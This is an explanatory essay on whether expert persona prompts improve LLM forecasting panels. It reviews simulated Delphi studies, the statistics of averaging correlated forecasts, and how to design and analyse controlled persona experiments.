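Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing, and each gives an estimate with reasons before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, which makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to dominate. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

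In the simulated version, each panellist is a language model with a different persona, and another call to the model does the facilitator's job.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of panel. Its procedure, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), divides a risk into factors such as the number of attackers and the probability that an attack succeeds. It then requires an estimate of each factor for AI systems of increasing ability, measured by the hardest benchmark task a system can solve.

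Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine risk models in two rounds, with a facilitated discussion in between. Simulated experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked all of these for implausible values. The researchers then fitted probability distributions to the estimates and combined the distributions by random simulation, so both an expert's best guess and their stated uncertainty affect the final result.

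The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed most with one another about these quantities. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about the most capable AI systems. The true values are unknown, so this comparison measures agreement with people rather than accuracy.

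### Five personas and benchmark results

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Fritz also co-authored the risk-modelling study. Each panel has five personas, which for cybersecurity are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The system prompt contains the persona, and the user message contains the evidence, which is the same for every panellist.

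To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates and descriptions, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the panel's average estimate and the true rate was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing the mean of the visible rates gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points.

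Most of that accuracy came from what the models knew about particular AI systems. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation with the true rates fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. A model given a single prompt without a persona could have used the same knowledge.

The benchmark check doesn't test personas or the Delphi procedure, because it used a single round with no feedback or revision, and Lorenz and Fritz report no comparison with panellists who had no persona. The high correlations show that these models can estimate such rates well, but not that using a panel helped.

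Comparisons with human panels are a looser test, because human panels disagree with each other. In an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, two groups of experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI assistance was to develop working malware. The groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points per task. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5.0 points, and one simulated with Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8.

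The simulated and human panels agreed less on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the median was about 65 millimetres for both simulated panels and 120 millimetres for the human panel.

### Changing the persona or the model

Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much the personas mattered, using the ransomware questions that the nine human experts had answered. The table shows the typical gap between two estimates for the same task.

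| What differed between the estimates | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Model, with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Switching models made twice as much difference as switching personas before feedback, and almost nine times as much after it. The gap between models was much larger on some questions. When asked how many attackers would be active if they had the most capable AI, the Opus 4.1 panel gave a median of 175 and the GPT-5.1 panel gave 27, although both had the same five personas. The human median was 30.

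Even the 2.4-point gap between personas may overstate their effect, because some or all of it could be run-to-run noise, which Lorenz and Fritz do not report. The gap between models also includes noise, but noise can't explain all of it if the same noise produces a gap of at most 2.4 points between personas.

In a separate test on the malware questions, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas. The panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1, and the direction depended on the model. They call these differences small compared with the 16.6-point difference between the human panels. A better comparison would be the difference between two runs of the same simulated panel, which is the difference to expect if the choice of personas had no effect.

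Using five identical personas is close to running the prompt five times without a persona, so this is almost the comparison needed to judge a persona panel. But the malware questions have no known answers, so the test shows only how far the estimates moved, not which panel was more accurate. The same swap on the benchmark questions would have measured accuracy.

The personas were more apparent in the written explanations than in the numerical forecasts. About 19% of GPT-5.1's explanations and 10% of Opus 4.1's included a reference to the assigned role or background, while the human experts never mentioned theirs.

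### Tracing a claim that personas help

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes a stronger claim for personas. It discusses simulated experts as a cheaper alternative to human ones and states that researchers have demonstrated that prompting, such as giving models expert personas, "had a positive effect on outputs". Its only source for this is *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024).

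That study does not support the claim. Selby and colleagues asked models for prior distributions, which express what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the data. One experiment covered typical effect sizes in psychology, which other researchers had asked six specialists about in interviews. The models answered as an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert.

Changing the expert's branch of psychology had no noticeable effect on the models' answers. Changing the role from non-expert to expert had some effect, and several models gave more cautious distributions as experts. But nobody knows the correct distribution, so a change in the answers isn't evidence of an improvement. The paper's other tests, on weather data and missing values, compare models with one another and with statistical methods, but don't compare expert roles with plain prompts.

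The claim may come from the paper's description of its method, where Selby and colleagues write that impersonating an expert can improve a model's performance. They cite *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski and colleagues, 2023), in which a small model, Vicuna-13B, answered MMLU exam questions better as an expert in the question's field than as an expert in another field. On high-school macroeconomics, however, it did little better than guessing even as an expert in that subject.

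The evidence therefore traces back to a comparison of matched and mismatched expert roles on exam questions, using a 2023 model. In later experiments with more roles and models, matching the role to the subject made almost no difference on the same exam.

Jackson and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere, warning that simulated experts still need validation and that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems is circular. In their research agenda, they prioritize comparing models over comparing prompting methods, which fits the results from the ransomware questions.

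### Why an average beats its typical member

The benefit of averaging follows from an exact identity. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, state it for forecasts of a single event, crediting earlier work by Krogh and Vedelsby. Write each forecast as pᵢ, their average as p̄ and the outcome as o. Each forecast's error then has two parts:

pᵢ − o = (p̄ − o) + (pᵢ − p̄)

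Square both sides and average over the forecasts. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. What remains is

mean of individual Brier scores = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose three personas give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.1667. The average forecast, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.0067 is the variance of the three forecasts.

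Since a variance is never negative, the average forecast can't score worse than its members do on average. It can score worse than the best member, as it does here, but a user doesn't know in advance which member that will be. The identity holds regardless of why the forecasts differ, so averaging improves on the members' average score whether the differences come from personas, paraphrases or random noise. That improvement is therefore not evidence that personas are useful.

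More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the average better. If the personas had answered 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the variance would be nine times as large, at 0.06. But their mean squared error would also rise, to 0.22, and the average forecast would still score 0.16. Exaggerated personas can make averaging look very effective only by making the individual forecasts worse.

The gains from averaging across real prompts are modest. Averaging two forecasts that differ by d improves on the mean of their scores by the variance of the forecasts, which is d²/4. In the 38-prompt experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the short superforecaster persona moved forecasts by about 12 percentage points, so averaging each persona forecast with its control forecast would gain about 0.12²/4, or 0.0036. The prompt that only repeated the question moved forecasts by about 10 points, so averaging its forecasts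 with the control forecasts would gain about 0.0025, which is most of the gain from the persona.

For the ransomware questions, the gaps between personas imply a gain of roughly 0.0001 from averaging, and the gaps between models imply a gain of roughly 0.0006. In the European survey simulation, at least half the personas typically gave the same number, so averaging could remove hardly any variance.

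Feedback between rounds improves a panel's mean forecast only if it moves the mean towards the truth. If all the panellists moved to the existing mean, their individual scores would improve on average, but the mean would score the same as before.

### Errors that the whole panel shares

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions and keeps those that the panellists share. Suppose each forecast has a random error with standard deviation s. Error here means the gap between the forecast and the probability that the evidence supports, so luck in the outcome doesn't count. Suppose also that the errors of any two forecasts have correlation r. Adding up k forecasts gives k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the total by k² gives

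variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. The table shows the standard deviation of the average when each forecast has an error of 0.10 (10 percentage points).

| Forecasts averaged | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
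| 100 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

When forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten forecasts is barely better than using one, and adding another ninety makes almost no difference. The average of two forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 is more accurate than the average of a hundred with a correlation of 0.9. Personas on one model share its training data, its knowledge and most of its habits of reasoning, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Nobody has measured the correlation for persona forecasts of resolved events.

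One of the ransomware questions shows that changing the persona or the model may not remove a shared error. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average payment, and the human experts read it that way. In both simulated panels, four of the five personas instead started from the product of the two numbers, about $165,000. The defensive security specialist was the exception in both models, which could be an effect of the persona or a coincidence.

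The first-round mean was about $254,000 in each panel, less than half the intended figure. Feedback then made the Opus 4.1 panel's estimate less accurate. Its specialist had estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI system, but called this "an outlier on the high side" and cut it to $275,000. That change alone would lower the panel's mean to $194,000. The GPT-5.1 specialist kept its original interpretation and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

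Clarifying the question solved the problem. When Lorenz and Fritz stated that the amount was conditional on payment, every persona in both panels started within 6% of $550,000.

### Panels of different models

Different models are trained differently, so their errors may be less alike. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested combinations of five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Four were the standard models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, and the fifth was an open model that Mantic had trained further on forecasting questions. All five worked from research collected in advance, and each answered every question three times.

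The researchers then scored every possible combination of five forecasts that used no model more than three times. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers also removed each of these models in turn and chose the best combination without it. On a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the score fell by about 1.7 points without Grok 4, about 0.6 without the specially trained model, and less than 0.1 without GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

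Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it was valuable because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could almost replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues present the mixed team as evidence against taking every forecast from one model. But they allowed at most three forecasts per model, so their search could not have chosen a team of five from a single model. They also chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions, which probably makes it look better than it would on new questions, and they gave no confidence intervals.

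A second analysis in the paper comes closer to a fair comparison. It averages each model's forecasts over three repeats, then blends those averages in varying proportions. Blending GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points. Adding the specially trained model to the blend gained about 2.7 points. Even a model from a different company may add little once the average already includes several repeats, though a model with different training can add more.

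The correlations in this study are between forecasts, not errors. Two good forecasters will agree partly because both are right, so a high correlation between their forecasts doesn't prove that the forecasters share mistakes.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also supports mixing models. The researchers used forecasts from 70 model configurations on ForecastBench, which also supplied the questions for the 38-prompt experiment. They divided the configurations into 16 comparison groups, some of which overlapped, each with more than 1,000 shared subquestions. In each group, they looked for pairs of weaker forecasters that could match the strongest one.

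In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. In all 16, at least one such pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. Groups averaged about 70 pairs, so some successes may reflect the number of pairs available. The researchers used separate training data to learn how much weight to give each forecast, and these weights mattered. The weights can also correct forecasts that are generally too extreme or not extreme enough, but a control experiment indicated that this correction alone usually could not explain the gains.

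Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help. One reason is that the benefit of each new forecast shrinks quickly under the formula for correlated errors. A new member may also be less accurate than the existing ones, which raises the average individual error in the identity.

### Personas against plain repeats

The evidence for mixing models does not carry over to personas, which leave the model unchanged. A persona panel also makes several calls to the model, and repeated calls help even with an identical prompt. To separate the two benefits, divide the variance of a forecast's error into three independent parts: m from the model itself, w from the particular wording or persona, and n from run-to-run noise. The expected squared errors are then

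one answer: m + w + n

k repeats of one prompt: m + w + n/k

k personas, one answer each: m + (w + n)/k

Suppose the three parts have standard deviations of 9, 2 and 4 percentage points. One answer then has an expected squared error of 0.0101. Averaging five repeats reduces it to 0.0088, and averaging five personas reduces it to 0.0085. A researcher who compared the persona panel with a single plain answer would credit the personas with the whole reduction of 0.0016, although repetition alone accounts for four-fifths of it.

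The remaining fifth doesn't depend on expertise either. Five neutral paraphrases of the prompt would provide it if changing the wording moved the forecasts as much as changing the persona does.

This calculation assumes that the personas' effects cancel out, but the effects of roles that carry a stance may not. In the company-filings audit by Asaad and colleagues, the short seller and the risk manager both lowered scores substantially, and no role raised them nearly as much. The average shift across all nine investor roles was about −0.06. Averaging the whole panel would preserve that shift, even over many repeated runs.

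No published study appears to have scored a persona panel on resolved events against the same number of answers to a plain prompt. Neither of the two studies of mixed models compared personas with repeated answers to a plain prompt. Lorenz and Fritz compared five specialist personas with five copies of another persona, but only on questions without known answers.

The closest test of whether a panel of personas improves accuracy is the European survey simulation by Iadisernia and Camassa. The personas' median was about as accurate as the median of 100 repeated runs without persona descriptions. There were far more personas than repeats, but a median of 100 repeats already has little run-to-run noise.

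## How to design a controlled comparison

A fair test of a role prompt changes only the role and repeats each forecast often enough to separate the role's effect from noise. No published study appears to have done both on questions that later resolved. Any team with access to a model and forecasting questions could run such a test.

### Start with the claim

Researchers should decide which claim they want to test before writing prompts, because different claims need different data. They need outcomes to show that a role improves accuracy, so they have to wait for the questions to resolve.

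A team can test whether a role pushes forecasts in one direction without knowing the outcomes, so the test could take just a day. The team first has to label each question by whether "yes" would be bad news, so that every question has a predicted direction. Without those labels, an average could hide the effect. For example, a model playing a short seller might raise the probability that unemployment will rise and lower the probability that profits will rise, and averaging over both questions would hide the two shifts.

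To show that a role makes forecasts less repeatable, researchers need to run the same prompt several times with the role and several times without it.

### Six conditions and their prompts

Six conditions cover the main alternative explanations for a role's apparent effect. All six share one user message, such as this one:

> Date of forecast: 15 January 2027.
>
> Question: Will the euro-area unemployment rate for June 2027, as first published by Eurostat, be above 6.5%?
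>
> Evidence: [full text of the same data table and six news articles]
>
> Use the evidence and anything else you know. Explain your reasoning in up to 150 words. End with a line in the form "Forecast: X%".

Only the system prompt differs.

| Condition | System prompt |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | (empty) |
| Task-general baseline | Estimate the probability of the event in the question. |
| Neutral text | This request is part of a batch. The questions in the batch cover several topics and countries. Estimate the probability of the event in the question. |
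| Matched expert | You are a labour economist. You have spent twenty years studying employment, wages and unemployment in Europe. Estimate the probability of the event in the question. |
| Mismatched expert | You are a public-health doctor. You have spent twenty years studying influenza, measles and vaccination in Europe. Estimate the probability of the event in the question. |
| Stance-bearing role | You are a short seller. You have spent twenty years betting on falling share prices in Europe. Estimate the probability of the event in the question. |

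A baseline with no system prompt shows whether having one matters at all. Some open models insert a default system prompt when the field is empty, so researchers should check the full text that reaches the model.

Comparing the neutral text with the baseline measures the effect of extra words that carry no role. This effect can be large. In the 38-prompt experiment, printing the question twice seems to have moved forecasts by about 10 points. The neutral text and the three roles each add 17 words here, but a real study should match token counts, because models process tokens rather than words.

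Comparing the matched-expert prompt with the neutral text is the main test of whether expertise helps. Both prompts are the same length, so length can't explain a difference in their results.

Comparing a matched expert with a mismatched one shows whether the expert's field matters or whether any expert title would have the same effect. Both conditions should use the same set of role texts. If the question set has five topics with one expert each, the public-health doctor is the matched expert on health questions and a mismatched expert on economic ones. Each role text should also stay the same for every question in a topic, because a persona written for a single question can contain hints about the answer.

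Comparing the short-seller prompt with the labour-economist prompt shows the effect of a leaning, since both prompts specify a job and twenty years' experience. Unlike the prompt in the company-filings audit, the short-seller prompt doesn't tell the model to look for bad news. A team that also wants to test that instruction should put it in a separate condition, without the job title. On topics where a short seller makes no sense, the team can use another role with a clear leaning.

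Each role prompt adds text to the baseline and removes nothing. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a short superforecaster prompt that instead dropped the control prompt's opening request to answer the question and went straight from the persona to "Then provide a probabilistic estimate". Even this small change could matter, because the effect they were trying to measure was also small.

### Several wordings for each persona

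If a study uses only one wording per persona, nobody can tell whether a shift comes from the persona or the wording. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models portray demographic groups, addressed this by using two phrasings of every prompt template and keeping the task text fixed. Its review of 47 earlier papers found three common ways to assign a role: directly ("You are a..."), in the third person ("Think of a...") and as an interview. The choice among them affected how stereotyped the models' answers were.

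Paraphrases of an expert role should all use the same format. "You are a labour economist", "You work as a labour economist" and "Your profession is labour economics" are similar enough to count as paraphrases, but "Think of a labour economist" could turn the task into guessing what somebody else would forecast.

The baseline and the neutral text need paraphrases too, or the role conditions will contain a source of variation that the others lack. An empty system prompt can't be paraphrased, so one solution is to write three complete sets of wordings, each with its own version of the instructions in the user message. Within a set, all six conditions use the same user message. The question, evidence, date and answer line stay the same across sets.

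### Repeated runs

Each prompt also needs at least two runs, because the difference between two answers to the identical prompt measures run-to-run noise directly. Suppose a study uses k wordings and r runs of each. If w is the variance due to wording and n is the variance due to noise, the average forecast for one persona on one question has a variance of

w/k + n/(kr)

With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 2 points for wording and 4 for noise, the average over three wordings with two runs each has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Six wordings with one run each would reduce it to 1.8 for the same number of calls. Three wordings with two runs each is still the better design, because researchers need repeated runs to separate wording variation from noise and to test whether a role makes a model less repeatable.

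### Why temperature 0 is not enough

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in batch size. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the result because computers round after each step. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

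These differences are usually tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, they can reverse the order, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They processed the same texts alone and in batches of 32, then compared the model's top choice at 32,640 points. The top choice differed at 45 points (0.14%) in one common number format and at 320 (0.98%) in a less precise one. When they processed each text alone twice, nothing changed, so batching caused the differences.

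Even a small chance of change per token adds up over a long answer. If each token independently had a 0.98% chance of changing, a five-token answer would change about 5% of the time and a 100-token answer about 63% of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) concludes that shorter answers are less affected because fewer tokens can vary. A forecast that follows a page of reasoning is therefore more likely to be affected than a percentage given alone, although a changed word in the reasoning does not necessarily change the final number.

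In a related model, batching disturbed about half of the steps for texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16, but none for texts of 512 tokens. A role prompt makes the input longer, so it could in principle change a model's repeatability through arithmetic alone. Only a comparison with neutral text of the same length can rule this out.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test at temperature 0.

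Researchers often can't choose temperature 0. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) repeated its runs instead. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. It also warns that Claude Sonnet 5 accepts the request but silently ignores the setting. A team could therefore report results "at temperature 0" that it collected at the model's default.

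Even if a model gives the same answer every time to one prompt, rewording the prompt may change the answer. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0, sometimes unchanged and sometimes with synonyms or light rephrasing. For GPT-4o mini, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs when the prompts were identical and 57% when they were reworded. For a small Llama model, the figures were 9% and 27%. Nicholson counted any difference in the text, and the tasks were things like haiku and gardening advice, so the percentages don't carry over to forecasts. But they show that a model can be fairly consistent on one wording and much less so across paraphrases.

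The default temperature is better for most tests because it produces the variation that ordinary users get. Aitchison and colleagues used each model's default and counted all variation between runs as part of the forecaster, whether it came from random sampling, search results or the server.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should resolve after the model's training data ends, which prevents the simplest form of look-ahead leakage. Ideally they should also resolve after the researchers have collected all the forecasts, so that no search result can reveal an outcome.

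The questions should cover several topics and sources, because a role may improve forecasts of elections but not of the weather. Schoenegger and colleagues drew their 100 questions from eight sources, and forecasts stayed closer to 50% on questions built from financial and economic data series than on those from Metaculus, Polymarket or Wikipedia. A test with only one source would show how far roles move forecasts on just that kind of question.

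Most of the questions should have uncertain answers. One of those 100 asked whether a vaccine against Fusobacterium, a type of bacteria, would exist by 15 December 2024, a week after the date of the question set. Any sensible forecaster would answer close to 0%, with or without a role. If the true probability of an event is 2% and a role doubles the forecast from 2% to 4%, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.0004, so a question set full of such events would make every role look harmless.

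To screen out near-certain questions, researchers can collect one pilot forecast per question and limit how many fall below 10% or above 90%. They should then discard the pilot forecasts. Some questions pass the screen only because of noise in the pilot, and their next forecasts will tend to be more extreme. If the pilot forecasts also served as the baseline, the role would seem to make the forecasts more extreme.

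### Pinned evidence and free search

Roles can change what a model looks for as well as how it interprets what it finds. These effects call for two separate experiments.

With pinned evidence, a person or a model with no persona collects the source material in advance. Every document must predate the forecast, because a cutoff at the resolution date would let in weeks or months of news published after the forecast was made.

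The researchers should also verify that every condition received identical text. In the company-filings audit, Asaad and colleagues recorded an identifier for every passage and measured the overlap between the roles' passages on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The overlap was exactly 1 with the neutral search, but about 0.66 for a typical filing when each role influenced its own search.

In a free-search experiment, the model finds its own sources, so the experiment measures the total effect of a role prompt on a user of a forecasting tool. The results are noisier than with fixed evidence because search results change from hour to hour and a role may lead to more searches as well as different ones. Researchers should save every query and document. Pooling the two experiments would obscure where the effect comes from, because a role might greatly change what evidence a model finds without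 changing how it weighs fixed evidence.

### Running the calls

Each forecast should come from a new session containing only one question. If a model's earlier answers are in its context, its later ones are no longer independent. In Nicholson's experiment, feeding GPT-4o mini its previous answer made its outputs at temperature 0 more alike, which would make a forecaster look more repeatable than it is. The small Llama model's outputs became less alike. Any memory feature should be off, because a stored user profile can shift a model's judgement much as a role can. Any cache that returns saved answers to repeated prompts should also be off, because a saved answer would look like perfect consistency.

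A team should send all the calls for one question close together, in random order, before moving to the next question. If it instead collects all the baseline forecasts on Monday night and all the expert forecasts on Tuesday afternoon, a difference between them could come from the role, from heavier server traffic or from an update the provider made in between.

A fixed version of the model also matters. Schoenegger and colleagues specified dated versions, such as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet release of 22 October 2024, instead of a general name that the provider could reassign to a newer model. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it returns a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes. If the fingerprint changes during the experiment, researchers can compare conditions separately before and after the change.

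### Refusals and missing answers

Some roles make a model more likely to refuse, as wrong-field expert roles did with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Wharton exam study. Refusals were rarer in the 38-prompt experiment, but uneven. GPT-4o refused 4.3% of requests and Llama 3.1 405B refused 0.8%. Many prompts had 391 forecasts to compare with the control, but one that stressed the user's personal stakes had only 360.

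Missing answers can make a role prompt seem to change accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on 800 easy questions and 0.25 on 200 hard ones, for an overall score of 0.17. If a role prompt made the model refuse the hard questions but left its other forecasts unchanged, the overall score would be 0.15. The role would seem to improve the score by 0.02, which is more than the improvement from the best prompt in the 38-prompt experiment.

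Asaad and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only the filings that had valid answers in every condition. That makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to material that never triggers a refusal. The rule can also discard a lot of data. If a study makes 36 calls per question and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 30% of questions will lose at least one answer. A looser rule keeps a question if every wording in every condition has at least one valid answer out of two. Under the same assumption, it would discard about 0.2% of questions. Real refusals tend to cluster on particular questions, so the actual loss under the looser rule would be larger.

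When an answer contains no readable number, the researchers can resend the identical prompt, up to a limit that is the same in every condition. They should publish each condition's refusal rate next to its accuracy, and check whether the conclusion still holds if they score each refusal as a forecast of 50%.

Answers in which the model drops its assigned role should stay in the data. Lutz and colleagues removed self-descriptions in which the model reverted to being an AI assistant, which made sense because they were studying portrayals of people. A forecasting study tests the effect of adding a role prompt, and sometimes the model doesn't follow it. Excluding those answers would limit the test to successful role-play, which users can't guarantee.

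### What to preregister

A study with six conditions allows 15 pairwise comparisons, each with several possible measures, so at least one difference will probably look significant by chance. Researchers should preregister one primary contrast and one measure, such as the difference in Brier score between the matched-expert and neutral-text conditions, so that they can't choose the most striking result afterwards.

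The choice of analysis, like the choice of contrast, can change a study's result. In the 38-prompt experiment, the base-rate prompts significantly beat the control in one preregistered analysis but not in the other. The team had specified the primary analysis in advance, so readers know which result to give the most weight.

The plan should also state the smallest effect that matters, such as an improvement of 0.005 in the Brier score or an average shift of 3 percentage points towards bad news. Without this threshold, researchers may report a trivial difference from a large study as a discovery, or treat a small study's failure to find a difference as proof of no effect.

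The remaining entries are the full text of every prompt, the list of personas, the model versions, the labels for good and bad news, and the rules for excluding questions and handling refusals. If the personas can still be changed, a team can keep rewording the economist persona until its forecasts score well.

### Confirming the best persona

Searching for a good persona by testing many and picking the best exaggerates its benefit. Suppose a team tries 20 personas that make no difference, and each measured change in the Brier score has an independent random error of 0.0055, roughly the standard error in the 38-prompt experiment. The best of the 20 will appear to improve the score by about 0.010 on average.

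A second set of questions removes this advantage, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to new ones. The second study by Schoenegger and colleagues reused the first study's 100 questions, so a prompt that happened to suit those questions could score well in both studies. The confirmation test needs only the winning persona and the neutral text, and the researchers should choose the winner before they see any new outcomes.

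### The cost of the full design

With 1,000 questions, a number that depends on the size of effect the team wants to detect, the full design requires

1,000 questions × 6 conditions × 3 wordings × 2 runs = 36,000 calls per model

That is 36 calls per question and 6,000 per condition. Each condition has 3,000 pairs of answers to identical prompts, which is enough for a good estimate of run-to-run noise. The next table shows how changing the design affects the total.

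| Design, with 1,000 questions | Calls per model |
|---|---|
| Full design with pinned evidence | 36,000 |
| Full design with pinned evidence, repeated with free search | 72,000 |
| Neutral text, matched expert and stance-bearing role only | 18,000 |
| Neutral text and one chosen persona, as a confirmation test | 12,000 |
| Six conditions with one wording and one run | 6,000 |

The cost depends mostly on how long the evidence and the model's reasoning are. With 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output per call, the full design uses 108 million input tokens and 14.4 million output tokens. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that would cost $360. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer, the total would rise to about $2,200.

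A team that can't afford the full design should drop conditions before wordings or repeats. Keeping all six conditions with one wording and one run costs a sixth as much, but like most of the published experiments, it can't separate a role's effect from the effects of wording and chance.

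## How to analyse the results and choose a sample size

The analysis starts from the paired difference. For each question, a researcher takes the squared error of the forecast with the role and subtracts the squared error of the same model's baseline forecast:

D = (p_role − o)² − (p_baseline − o)²

The average of D over all questions estimates the role's effect on the Brier score, and a negative average favours the role. Subtracting one condition's average score from the other's gives the same estimate if both conditions answered every question. But treating the two sets of scores as independent samples would greatly overstate the uncertainty.

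### Why pairing removes question difficulty

Scores differ far more between questions than between prompts. Suppose the baseline prompt produces a forecast of 20% for an event, the role prompt produces 22%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.61. On an easier question, the forecasts are 5% and 4%, the event doesn't happen, and the squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0016. The scores on the two questions are about 0.6 apart, but the paired differences (role minus baseline) are −0.03 and −0.001.

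Wang (2025) makes the same point with exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one candidate scored 60% last year and another scored 50% this year, last year's exam may have been easier. The 10-point gap is better evidence of a difference in ability if both candidates sat the same exam.

The 38-prompt experiment shows how much pairing can reduce the number of questions a study needs. Each model's squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.17, so the difference between two unrelated scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.22. For the short superforecaster persona, Schoenegger and colleagues report a paired standard deviation of 0.114. The required number of questions grows with the square of the difference's standard deviation, so an unpaired comparison would need nearly four times as many.

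A little algebra shows what variation remains after pairing. Because o² appears in both squared errors, it cancels:

D = p_role² − p_baseline² − 2o(p_role − p_baseline)

Only the last term depends on the outcome, so if the event has a true probability q and the role shifts the forecast by d, the variance of D is 4q(1 − q)d². *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives this formula to compare forecasting agents with market prices, and it applies equally to comparing a role with a baseline. When q is 50%, the standard deviation of D equals the size of the shift, so a 10-point shift gives a standard deviation of 0.10. If the role leaves the forecast unchanged, D is zero whatever the outcome.

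### Clustering by question

A study with 100 questions and four models has 400 paired differences but only 100 outcomes. If a persona leads all four models to give an event a higher probability and the event happens, all four scores improve. A standard error calculated as if these were four independent improvements will be too small.

For the short superforecaster persona, 389 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.114 give a standard error of 0.0058. If the four models' differences on the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error would be about 0.0090. The 95% interval for the persona's effect would then run from about −0.024 to +0.012, instead of −0.017 to +0.005.

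The simplest solution is to average the differences for each question across models, wordings and runs, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the effect each time. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* on 965 questions with five forecasts each, keeping all five together whenever a question was drawn.

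Paraphrases need the same treatment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asked each question in six wordings and counted the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. A mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each question accounts for only part of the correlation between answers, because the intercept captures only what all prompts have in common on that question. Several models' answers under one persona can still share an error.

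Some questions also depend on each other. The same unemployment figure will determine the answers to both "Will unemployment be above 6.5%?" and "Will unemployment be above 6.7%?", so these questions should be in the same cluster in the analysis.
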